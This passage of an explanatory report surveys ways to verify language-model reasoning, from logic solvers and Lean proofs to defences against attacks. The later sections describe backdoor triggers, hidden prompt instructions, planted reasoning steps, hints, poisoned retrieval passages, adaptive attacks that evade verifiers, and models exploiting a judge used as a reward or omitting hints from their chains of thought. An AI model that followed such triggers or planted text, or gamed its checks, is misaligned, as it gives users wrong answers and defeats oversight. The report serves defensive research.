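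Their example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his father Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The source document grants it to children under 21 who live with a parent. One step of the chain puts Charlie's age at 18 at most. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the model supplies a common-sense premise:

$$\forall x, y:\ \text{age}(x, y) \le y - \text{birthYear}(x)$$

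The premise implies he is at most 2023 − 2005 = 18 years old, so the step follows, and the rest of the chain follows from the document.

The example also shows how easily a translation can lose information. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had put Charlie's age at 15 at most, the solver would have found that the premise contradicted it. But the premise sets only an upper limit, so a 12-year-old Charlie would satisfy both statements, and the step would be undetermined. To contradict the step, the premise would also have to set a lower limit of 17, the youngest that someone born in 2005 could be in 2023.

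The method was tested on chains of reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small puzzles made of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Answers right before checking | Chains validated | Validated chains with right answers | Right answers validated | Wrong answers validated |
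|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 56% | 11% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 26% | 21% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 17% | 10% |

Validation is good evidence that an answer is right on ProofWriter but very weak evidence on BioASQ, where the check validated right answers only about 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The check also rejected most of the right answers on BioASQ and SARA. Bad reasoning steps may have justified some of these rejections, but a user who accepted only validated answers to SARA's tax law questions would discard about five out of six right ones.

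The most common failure was that the model couldn't find premises to support a step. Ordinary writing leaves out many premises that readers take for granted, but strict logic requires them to be stated. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, the share of validated chains fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA.

Searching for premises can also lead the system to accept a step it should reject, because the model is looking for a premise that would make the step follow and may invent one. A language model acting as judge found 84–93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the questions, and found that 87–96% of the premises attributed to the question or document were supported there. So even if the solver is exact, the models used before and after it can make mistakes.

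Feng and colleagues also told the model why each chain failed and had it revise the chain. This feedback mostly helped the model write chains that would pass validation. On ProofWriter, the share of validated chains rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the accuracy of all answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%, and the share of validated chains with right answers fell from 94.1% to 90.1%. Accuracy rose on the other two datasets, but by less than 1.5 points.

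### Searching backward for the premises

A solver can test a conclusion against a long list of premises without knowing in advance which ones matter, but a language model that reasons forward from the same list often follows irrelevant ones. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead had the model start by assuming the conclusion is true, then look for premises that would support it.

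In one example, the premises are that the speaker takes an umbrella if it might rain on a day when they need to go out, that the forecast predicts rain, and that the speaker has to go to the office. To decide whether the speaker will take an umbrella today, the model looks for a rule that leads to taking one. It finds the first premise and then has to establish that it might rain and that the speaker needs to go out. The other two premises establish these conditions.

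Before the search, the system translates only the sentences it can confidently put into logic. A filter looks for suitable patterns, such as "if" and "then", and a language model compares each translation with the original. If the match is doubtful, the sentence stays in ordinary language. Even the published example has a questionable match, where a rule about days when it *might* rain becomes a formula with the condition WillRain.

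This method uses no solver. The language model reasons over the mixture of formulas and sentences and reviews its own steps, so unlike an exact program, it can overlook the difference between "might" and "will". Overlooking such differences helps when the translation is slightly wrong but causes errors when the differences matter.

The lack of a solver also affects the search. The procedure returns "true" if it reaches a hypothesis that the premises support, and "false" if it reaches one that they contradict. These two rules need steps that run in opposite directions. A supported hypothesis proves the conclusion only if each hypothesis is enough to establish the one before it, while a contradicted hypothesis disproves the conclusion only if the one before it couldn't be true without it. Suppose the speaker also carries an umbrella as a sunshade on hot days, and the model tries that explanation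 first. A cold day rules out that reason, but the speaker may still take the umbrella because of the rain. Pappus's geometers had the same difficulty with steps that can't be reversed.

Using GPT-4, Li and colleagues compared the full system, which works backward, with a version that reasoned forward but was otherwise the same. Working backward was more accurate on all five sets of logic problems, by 4.0 to 8.2 percentage points. These figures measure how well the model solves problems, not how often it would accept a wrong answer that someone else proposed.

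### When the solver gets the wrong question

Li and colleagues also measured how much translation reduces accuracy. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with Logic-LM, an earlier method that translates the entire problem and leaves the reasoning to a solver. Since the solver's own steps are always correct, they treat Logic-LM's accuracy as a rough measure of translation quality.

| Problems | GPT-4, ordinary reasoning | GPT-4, translation and solver | DeepSeek-R1, ordinary reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, translation and solver |
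|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 96.0% | 86.5% | 99.5% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 84.4% |
| ProntoQA | 94.8% | 90.5% | 99.6% | 84.2% |
| FOLIO | 72.4% | 73.8% | 93.0% | 72.5% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 76.9% | 62.1% |

The solver improved GPT-4's score on four of the five sets. It helped DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, on only one, and lowered its score by 20 points on FOLIO, whose problems were written by people in fairly natural language. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about these problems far more accurately than GPT-4 but was no better at translating them into a form the solver could use. The models are old now, but the comparison suggests that a model can improve a lot at reasoning without improving at translation.

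Accuracy is an imperfect measure of translation, because a bad translation can still lead to the right verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a formula translated with < in place of >. Both the original and the mistranslation are satisfiable, so a solver that reports only whether a solution exists returns the same verdict for both.

The effect of a translation error depends on the case being checked. Suppose the model translates the returns policy but reverses the inequality in the first rule, so that customers may return an unopened box 30 days or more after buying it. Cal's verdict stays the same because his box is open, so checking only his case would not reveal the error. Ana's correct answer becomes undetermined, which amounts to a false rejection. For Ben, the faulty rule permits the return and the second rule forbids it, so the test for contradictory premises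 exposes the error.

A solver can check a translation better when there is a trusted reference translation to compare it with. It tests whether each version follows from the other, and the two mean the same thing only if both tests succeed. A new question has no reference translation, so *Beyond Solver Verdicts* uses the results of such tests to train a model that scores a translation using only the original problem. The translation check then depends on a language model's judgement again.

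Another approach is to translate several times and compare the results. One translation of the shop's first rule might let customers return an unopened box within 30 days, and another might let them return a box *only* if it is unopened and within 30 days. A solver can find a situation that one version allows and the other forbids, such as Cal returning his opened box after 12 days. An employee who doesn't know logic can then say which version the shop meant.

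*NeuroSTAR* (2026) automates this for a logic that describes the order of events. Several models each produce a formula, a program works out how the formulas differ in meaning, and the models revise them until they converge. It got 96.4% and 100% of formulas right on two strictly filtered sets of test sentences, after the researchers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Some apparent translation errors may therefore come from faulty source text that has no single right translation. With laws, the models also struggled to settle on the basic statements that the formulas should be about.

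Models can converge on the same wrong translation, just as two solvers can agree on the same wrong answer. For example, every model might translate "if" as "only if". *VeriTrans* (2026) describes a related test that translates the logic back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original text, using an adjustable threshold for acceptance. A strict threshold should let fewer bad translations through but discard more good ones. Like a backward check, this test can also miss a misreading that occurs in both directions.

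### Amazon's policy checks

Amazon uses this method in a commercial product, Automated Reasoning checks, which translates written policies into solver logic, according to *VERAFI* (2025). The checks are part of Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications on language models. Amazon advertised verification accuracy of up to 99% when it made them generally available in August 2025.

That is the company's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best case. Customers also can't work out from it what false acceptance and false rejection rates to expect on their own chatbot's replies.

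Most of the VeriCoT researchers worked at Amazon Web Services, but the paper did not test the company's product. VeriCoT translated every question from scratch and had to find unstated premises in open-ended text. A company with a fixed returns policy can translate it once and have an employee review each rule, which should remove many of the errors. Each customer's message still needs a new translation, though, and the reviewed rules won't settle whether a box is "unopened" if the customer lifted the lid to look inside.

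*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which applies similar methods to computer programs, warns against treating its workflow as end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally established that all the translations are right. It proposes generating concrete test cases from the translated specification, so that users can notice when the specification doesn't match what they meant.

### Proofs in Lean

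Mathematics suits formal checking better than returns policies do, because its definitions are exact and its premises are usually explicit. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Authors can mark a step they haven't proved yet with the word "sorry". In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems and, according to Quartz (2026), also released Lean proofs of all ten with no "sorry" in them.

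Even a complete Lean proof has to start from acceptable axioms, because anything can be proved from contradictory ones. It also proves only the theorem as written in Lean, so a reader has to check that this is the theorem the announcement described.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language instead of Lean. DeepSeek trained a language model to grade the proofs, along with a second check on whether the faults it reported were real. The grades then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. Because this method needs no translation, it can handle mathematics that nobody has formalised. But *Position* (2026), which argues for combining language models with exact checkers, points out that a trained judge is only probably sound, and that even strong judges accept too many wrong answers to keep errors below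 1%. Using such a judge as a reward also brings the risk Gupta and Joshi describe, that the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

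Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after release and also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing OpenAI, attributes the discovery of the error to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a *Scientific American* report that outside experts found it.

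Lean catches a sign error that breaks an argument if someone has formalised the argument. Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that nobody had verified in Lean.

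The Lean proofs may also be unevenly spread. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to number theory, his specialty, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He warned that the community would take time to accept the results, though he was not dismissing anyone's work. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

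Mathematicians have to read the proofs in the unverified manuscripts, and some of these proofs are very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The article also reports that OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol labelled at least one of the high-profile results a "serious hallucination". Only a formal proof or an expert's review could show whether that rejection was correct.

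### A verified proof of something else

In September, OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a proof that passed in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two different proofs.

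If Hansen is right, the result stands, but the Lean check supports only the result, not the argument in the paper. Mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse part of it still have to check it themselves.

A later announcement led to a dispute over which theorem had been proved. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous problem, this one from particle physics. A group of physicists released the Lean code, and *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, then argued that the code proves a weak form of existence. The official problem statement explicitly excludes that form unless a proof also establishes further properties, and the post says OpenAI's proof doesn't. The blogger is a harsh critic of the whole enterprise, but the objection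 doesn't depend on finding a flaw in the proof. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says the physicists' own assessments mainly check that the Lean version matches the claims in ordinary language.

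## Experiments that plant an error, a hint or a hidden trigger

Most of the wrong answers in the experiments so far were unintentional. To test how well a check catches faults chosen to mislead, researchers plant the faults themselves. They know what they planted and where, so they can count how many faults the check catches and how often it flags a question with no planted fault. The results are more relevant to defence against deliberate faults than an average over unintentional mistakes.

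These experiments can still make a defence look better than it is, because researchers often test a new defence against an older attack, while a real attacker could study the defence and adjust. It therefore matters whether the attacker in an experiment knew about the defence.

If an attacker leaves the premises unchanged, the model can reach a wrong answer only through a faulty step. A perfect check of every step, including the move to the final answer, would find it. But there may be no faulty step if the attacker has changed a premise, or if a hint has led the model to an answer that it can also justify properly.

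### Fresh reasoning against the original answer

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, studied an attack in which a dishonest company between the user and the model adds a hidden instruction to the prompt. The instruction makes the model give a fixed answer whenever a trigger appears. They treated a backdoor as a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer, with no reasoning in between. If the model has to write out its reasoning, that reasoning may contradict the planted answer.

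The defence prompts the model to answer again, with a worked example that shows how to interpret the question, assess every option and only then choose. A verifier raises an alarm if the new answer differs from the original, or if the new reasoning contradicts the original answer or mentions a trigger or special rule. The user doesn't need to know what the trigger is. In the experiments, GPT-4 was the verifier.

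One question was about what you can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The compromised model wrote that comparing the two can help estimate distance, and that size is not the only factor in brightness. It then chose size, the attacker's option.

The table shows the share of triggered questions that raised an alarm, followed by the share of clean questions that did.

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | CSQA (everyday knowledge) | ARC (school science) | AQuA (algebra) |
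|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% / 28% | 85% / 23% | 82% / 9% | 73% / 60% |
| GPT-4 | 86% / 19% | 92% / 16% | 95% / 3% | 91% / 57% |
| Gemini | 87% / 26% | 72% / 24% | 87% / 6% | 81% / 77% |
| Llama 3 | 80% / 28% | 79% / 15% | 87% / 18% | 81% / 64% |

An alarm from GPT-4 on ARC is strong evidence of an attack, but an alarm from Gemini on AQuA is almost no evidence, because Gemini flags clean questions nearly as often as triggered ones. If attacks were rare, most alarms would be false even at the better rates. If one exam question in 100 carried a trigger, only about 4% of GPT-4's alarms on MMLU would be real.

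But some of the false alarms may have been useful. A model that answers an algebra question quickly and then works through it will often change its answer, and the new answer may be right. The alarm counts as false because nobody attacked the model, but the original answer could still have been wrong. Li and colleagues attribute most of the AQuA alarms to the models' weakness at mathematics, including a tendency to stray from the required format.

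They suggest reducing false alarms by looking only for contradictions within the new response. This would miss attacks where the fresh reasoning leads the model to the right answer, but the user could then use that answer. This version of the check would also accept the attacker's answer if the model wrote a consistent argument for it.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and planted a plausible line of reasoning from the trigger to the wrong answer. On GSM8K, the check caught 77% of these attacks with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini. When the task was to join the last letters of words, it caught 52% and 38%. It raised almost no false alarms on either task. All the attacks worked through the prompt, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a backdoor trained into the model.

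### A planted step that fits the answer

Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, give an example where Chain-of-Scrutiny fails. Shawn has five toys and gets two each from his mother and father, so he now has nine. A planted step then multiplies nine by 5 to give 45. When asked whether its reasoning contradicted its answer, the model answered no, explaining that the rule was arbitrary but consistently applied. In this case, the attacker had also corrupted the worked example that Chain-of-Scrutiny relies on.

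With the model GPT-OSS-20B, the planted step still appeared in 60–64% of responses under Chain-of-Scrutiny, compared with 87–90% without a defence. The defence did worse here than Li and colleagues reported against their informed attacker. The models were different, and corrupting the defence's own example probably made the attack harder to catch.

Multiplying 9 by 5 does give 45, so comparing the reasoning with the answer reveals no error. A step check also has to test whether the question supports multiplying by 5, which it doesn't. A backward check that hides Shawn's original five toys would solve *x* + 4 = 45 and get 41 instead of 5, and a clean second solver would answer 9. Any of these three checks should catch the error, as long as the verifier doesn't also follow the planted rule.

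*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate model to check each step. This model runs on the user's own hardware and reads the question, the reasoning chain and the answer. It marks each step as supported or unsupported, finds the first unsupported one, and then accepts or rejects the whole chain. A step that relies on an unsupported step also counts as unsupported.

They tested three types of attack. One introduces a rule or premise that the question doesn't support, as in Shawn's case. Another makes the model switch to a different way of reasoning when a hidden condition holds. In the third, the model settles on an answer first and then justifies it, or reaches a conclusion that its earlier steps don't support.

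Guo and colleagues trained the verifier on 4,000 chains with a label on every step. They spread the faults across early, middle and late steps so that the verifier couldn't learn to guess from position. Two other models had to agree on the quality of the labels and explanations, and people then reviewed a sample. After this first stage of training, the verifier relied too much on wording. In one chain, a step changed 813 − 125 to 813 + 125, but the verifier accepted that step and the correct arithmetic that followed because the surrounding text looked normal.

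A second stage rewarded the verifier for giving the right verdict, finding the right faulty steps, and giving a verdict that matched its own step labels. It penalized missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. Even so, it reduced false alarms from 9.1% to 7.0% for the verifier built on Qwen3-4B, from 18.7% to 12.0% for the one built on DeepSeek-R1-7B, and from 22.3% to 14.1% for the one built on Llama 3.2 3B.

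The next table gives scores on 4,100 chains. A verdict counts only if the verifier also labels every step correctly, and the score gives equal weight to attacked and clean chains.

| Verifier | Unsupported rule or premise | Hidden switch | Answer chosen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 69.1 | 50.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Chain-of-Scrutiny | 66.1 | 61.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, TraceGuard | 94.4 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
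| GPT-OSS-20B, no special training | 42.2 | 32.2 | 40.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Chain-of-Scrutiny | 79.8 | 76.4 | 81.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TraceGuard | 96.8 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, instructions only | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The strict scoring exaggerates some of the differences. Untrained GPT-OSS-20B was fairly good at judging individual steps, with F1 scores of 74–78%, but one wrong label loses credit for the whole chain. GPT-5.6-Terra, a much stronger model, scored almost perfectly, which suggests that a current model can easily find these faults if told what to look for. The main reasons to use a small verifier are that it is fast and keeps private reasoning off other companies' servers.

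The training carried over well to new types of attack but much less well to new subjects. A Qwen verifier trained only on hidden switches and clean chains scored above 93 on each of the other two types. After training on commonsense questions alone, the Qwen verifier scored 48.5 on symbolic puzzles, about half its score with full training. In a smaller experiment, the best verifier scored 76.4 on chains from a model whose work it had not seen in training. A defender often won't know which model an attacker will use, so 76.4 may be a better estimate of performance in practice than the scores above 90.

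Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker that could respond to the defence. A language model rewrote each corrupted chain up to 20 times, keeping the attack in place. After each rewrite, it received only the verifier's decision to accept or reject the chain. The verifier had caught all of these chains before the rewriting. The Qwen verifier eventually accepted 26.7% of the chains, compared with 80.0% for the same model without TraceGuard's training. For the Llama verifier, the figures were 37.9% and 88.0%.

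A different attack, which used the verifier's internal calculations, succeeded only 1.1–2.2% of the time. An attacker with access to those calculations could also run the rewriting attack, so the low figure probably means this method was weak. The 27–38% figure is the more realistic estimate, and it doesn't include attacks the verifier already misses.

### Training the model to refuse

Critical-CoT trains the model that solves the problem instead of adding a verifier. Truong and Le first gave a clean model questions that contained a planted trigger and told it to look for one. The model pointed out the trigger or the planted step, ignored it, and solved the problem normally. Truong and Le then removed the instructions and trained the model they wanted to protect on the questions and responses, mixed with clean examples.

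This made the model overcautious. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 13.4% of clean questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. A second stage of training used pairs of responses to teach the model which to prefer. The preferred response ignored the attack if there was one and solved clean questions without raising an alarm. The false alarm rate then fell to 1.0%.

These are the results on GSM8K when the attack came through corrupted worked examples in the prompt:

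| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after defence | Accuracy under attack, before and after defence | False alarms after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9% → 91.7% | 9.7% → 92.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.4% → 42.2% | 8.1% → 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% → 96.8% | 7.8% → 95.9% | 0.8% |

The planted step reappeared in fewer than 1% of responses. The defence also worked when the models were trained on arithmetic and tested on multiple-choice commonsense questions, or the other way round. In these tests, they detected 90–97% of the planted steps.

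A false alarm also does less harm here than in Chain-of-Scrutiny. If the model mistakes a harmless phrase for a trigger, it ignores the phrase and still solves the problem, usually with the same answer. The mistake would matter if the phrase contained one of the premises.

Truong and Le also tested backdoors that the attacker had trained into the model. The defence again suppressed the planted step almost completely, but GPT-OSS-20B answered only 72.4% of the attacked GSM8K questions correctly. The defence doesn't undo the damage from the attacker's training, which had left the model scoring only 74.4% on clean questions even before the defence.

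Adding a warning about triggers to every prompt worked less well. In one example, a model with a trained-in backdoor inserted the planted step despite the warning. In another, the model treated the harmless phrase "For Christmas" as suspicious.

The near-zero attack rates may not carry over to other triggers and attacks. Truong and Le describe the two main test triggers as unseen, but elsewhere they list the same two as examples of triggers in the training set. If the model did train on them, the test is weaker evidence that the defence works on new triggers. Both triggers also look out of place in a mathematics problem. The defence worked about as well in another test with a natural-sounding phrase, but the researchers did not study backdoors that respond to a topic or an intention. They adapted existing attacks to their tasks, and neither attack is designed to get past this training.

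Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) had a similar aim in *Thought Purity* but saw much smaller gains. They rewarded models for right answers and for marking suspicious questions and harmful steps. They tested two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using an existing prompt-based attack. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, the share of responses that did what the attacker wanted fell by only 2–9% of its original value. In the eighth, it fell by 40%, from 20% of responses to 12%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy under attack rose from 21.8% to 24.5%, compared with about 86% without an attack.

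The comparison also included models rewarded only for solving the task, not for spotting an attack. In five of the eight combinations, this training made the attack more successful. Practice at reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model better at resisting a planted step.

### Answers and hints that come before the reasoning

An attacker can also influence a model's reasoning by supplying an answer before the reasoning starts. Rongwu Xu, Zehan Qi and Wei Xu studied such attacks in 2024, and *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) cites their work as evidence that a harmless-looking false premise can systematically bias a model's conclusion. The effect resembles the anchoring that occurs without an attacker, except that here the attacker chooses the answer.

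TraceGuard can catch a model that chooses a wrong answer first, because the model needs a faulty step to justify it. A hint is harder to detect when it points to an answer that the model can support with a valid argument, or when the question leaves room for judgement. For example, a doctor's note that suggests a diagnosis could lead a model to emphasise the symptoms that fit, and every sentence in its chain of reasoning might still be true.

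In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Often it did not, which fits the mention rate of less than 20% that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites from earlier work.

These experiments also suggest a defence, which is to solve the question again without the hint. This can reveal an influence that a reader of the chain would miss because the chain leaves it out. If the two prompts are otherwise identical, a difference in the answers that persists over repeated runs must come from the hint.

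A single changed answer isn't enough, because models vary from one run to the next. Suppose a user guesses that Maria has 57 pencils left. With the guess in the prompt, the model answers 57 in 90% of runs, and without it in 5%. Let $q_1$ be the first rate and $q_0$ the second. The share of the 57s that the model would not have given without the guess is at least

$$\frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1} = \frac{0.90 - 0.05}{0.90} \approx 94\%$$

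The comparison works even if all the chains that end in 57 look equally convincing. It also works if the hint is right. If the model answers 39 only when the user suggests it, the answer is correct, but the model evidently needed the help and may fail on the next question. A verifier that rejects every answer that changes without the hint would wrongly reject 39, so the test is better at measuring the hint's influence than at judging whether an answer is correct.

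If the answer stays the same without the hint, the hint may still have influenced the original answer. A model that would have reached 39 on its own could have copied it from the user. The defender also has to know what to remove. A user's guess is easy to separate from the question, but a hint may be part of a document that also contains the premises.

### A false fact among the references

Many systems answer questions using web pages or other documents they retrieve. Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, tested what happens when someone corrupts one of those documents. They used 18 models and 100 questions each from Natural Questions and RealTime QA. Each question came with ten passages from a Google search, and the researchers corrupted the last one. In some tests it contained an instruction meant to override the user's, and in others, false facts that supported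 a wrong answer.

Their defence numbers the passages and shows the model a few worked examples. In these, the model lists the relevant passages, picks the most reliable ones, and answers using only those. A passage counts as reliable if most of the others support it. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Questions and prompt | No corruption | Planted instruction | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, ordinary prompt | 60% | 3% | 49% |
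| Natural Questions, defensive prompt | 63% | 50% | 58% |
| RealTime QA, ordinary prompt | 66% | 10% | 39% |
| RealTime QA, defensive prompt | 69% | 52% | 55% |

Averaged over all the models and both sets of questions, the defence raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points against planted instructions and 12 against false facts. It hardly changed accuracy on clean passages. However, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was tested with false facts on RealTime QA, the attacker's phrase appeared in 48% of responses with the defence, up from 31% without it. Accuracy also rose, which is possible because a response can contain both the right answer and the attacker's.

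One worked example shows why false facts are difficult for the other checks. The question asks which number comes right after 1, 4, 6, 8, 9 in a code sequence, and the right answer is 10. One passage gives the sequence as 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11, 13, 15. Another gives it as 1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, and a third confirms this by describing the code as the first seven non-prime numbers.

If a model relies on the first passage and answers 11, the answer passes all three checks, as it did when Maria's problem gave the wrong box size. In that passage, 11 comes after 9, working backward from 11 leads to 9, and a second solver that relies on the passage also gets 11. TraceGuard has the same limitation because it counts a step as supported if it follows from what the model received.

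Comparing the passages exposes the false one because the other two disagree with it. This tests the premise itself, which the other checks don't do. But it relies on most of the relevant passages being uncorrupted, and it can't work if only one passage deals with the question. Wang and colleagues corrupted one passage in ten and did not adapt the attacks to the defence.

### What the second solver shares with the first

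When a compromised model is run again on the same input, the trigger is still there. If the trigger works 95% of the time, the second run will give the attacker's answer about 95% of the time, however easy the question is. Comparing two runs can reveal ordinary mistakes, because they may lead to different wrong answers, but a backdoor with a fixed target usually produces the same wrong answer in both runs, so they agree.

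The simpler methods that Li and colleagues compared with Chain-of-Scrutiny show that a plain second run may achieve little. The hidden instruction worked on GPT-4 every time. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning exposed only 6–15% of the attacks on the four sets of multiple-choice questions, and asking it to think step by step exposed 14–38%. With GPT-3.5, thinking step by step exposed 60–78%. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models follow the attacker's rule more strictly. If so, a more capable model can be less effective at checking itself.

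Chain-of-Scrutiny did much better with the same compromised model because its worked example pushed the model into a different way of answering, which the attacker hadn't planned for. When the attacker did plan for it, detection fell. A more dependable approach is to change whatever the attacker controls, which depends on where the fault is:

| Where the fault is | Same model, same input | Different model, same input | Same model, planted text removed |
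|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trained into the model | Repeats the fault | Should expose it | Should expose it if the trigger is gone |
| Hidden instruction in the prompt | Repeats the fault | May repeat it | Should expose it |
| Hint or planted answer | Often repeats the fault | May repeat it | Should expose it |
| False fact in a document | Repeats the fault | Will probably repeat it | Exposes it only if the model has another source |

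Switching to another company's model is not enough if it receives the same faulty prompt. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of hidden instruction made each of the four models choose the attacker's option on 73–100% of triggered multiple-choice questions. The person running the check should send the user's original question directly to the second solver, bypassing the service that might have altered it.
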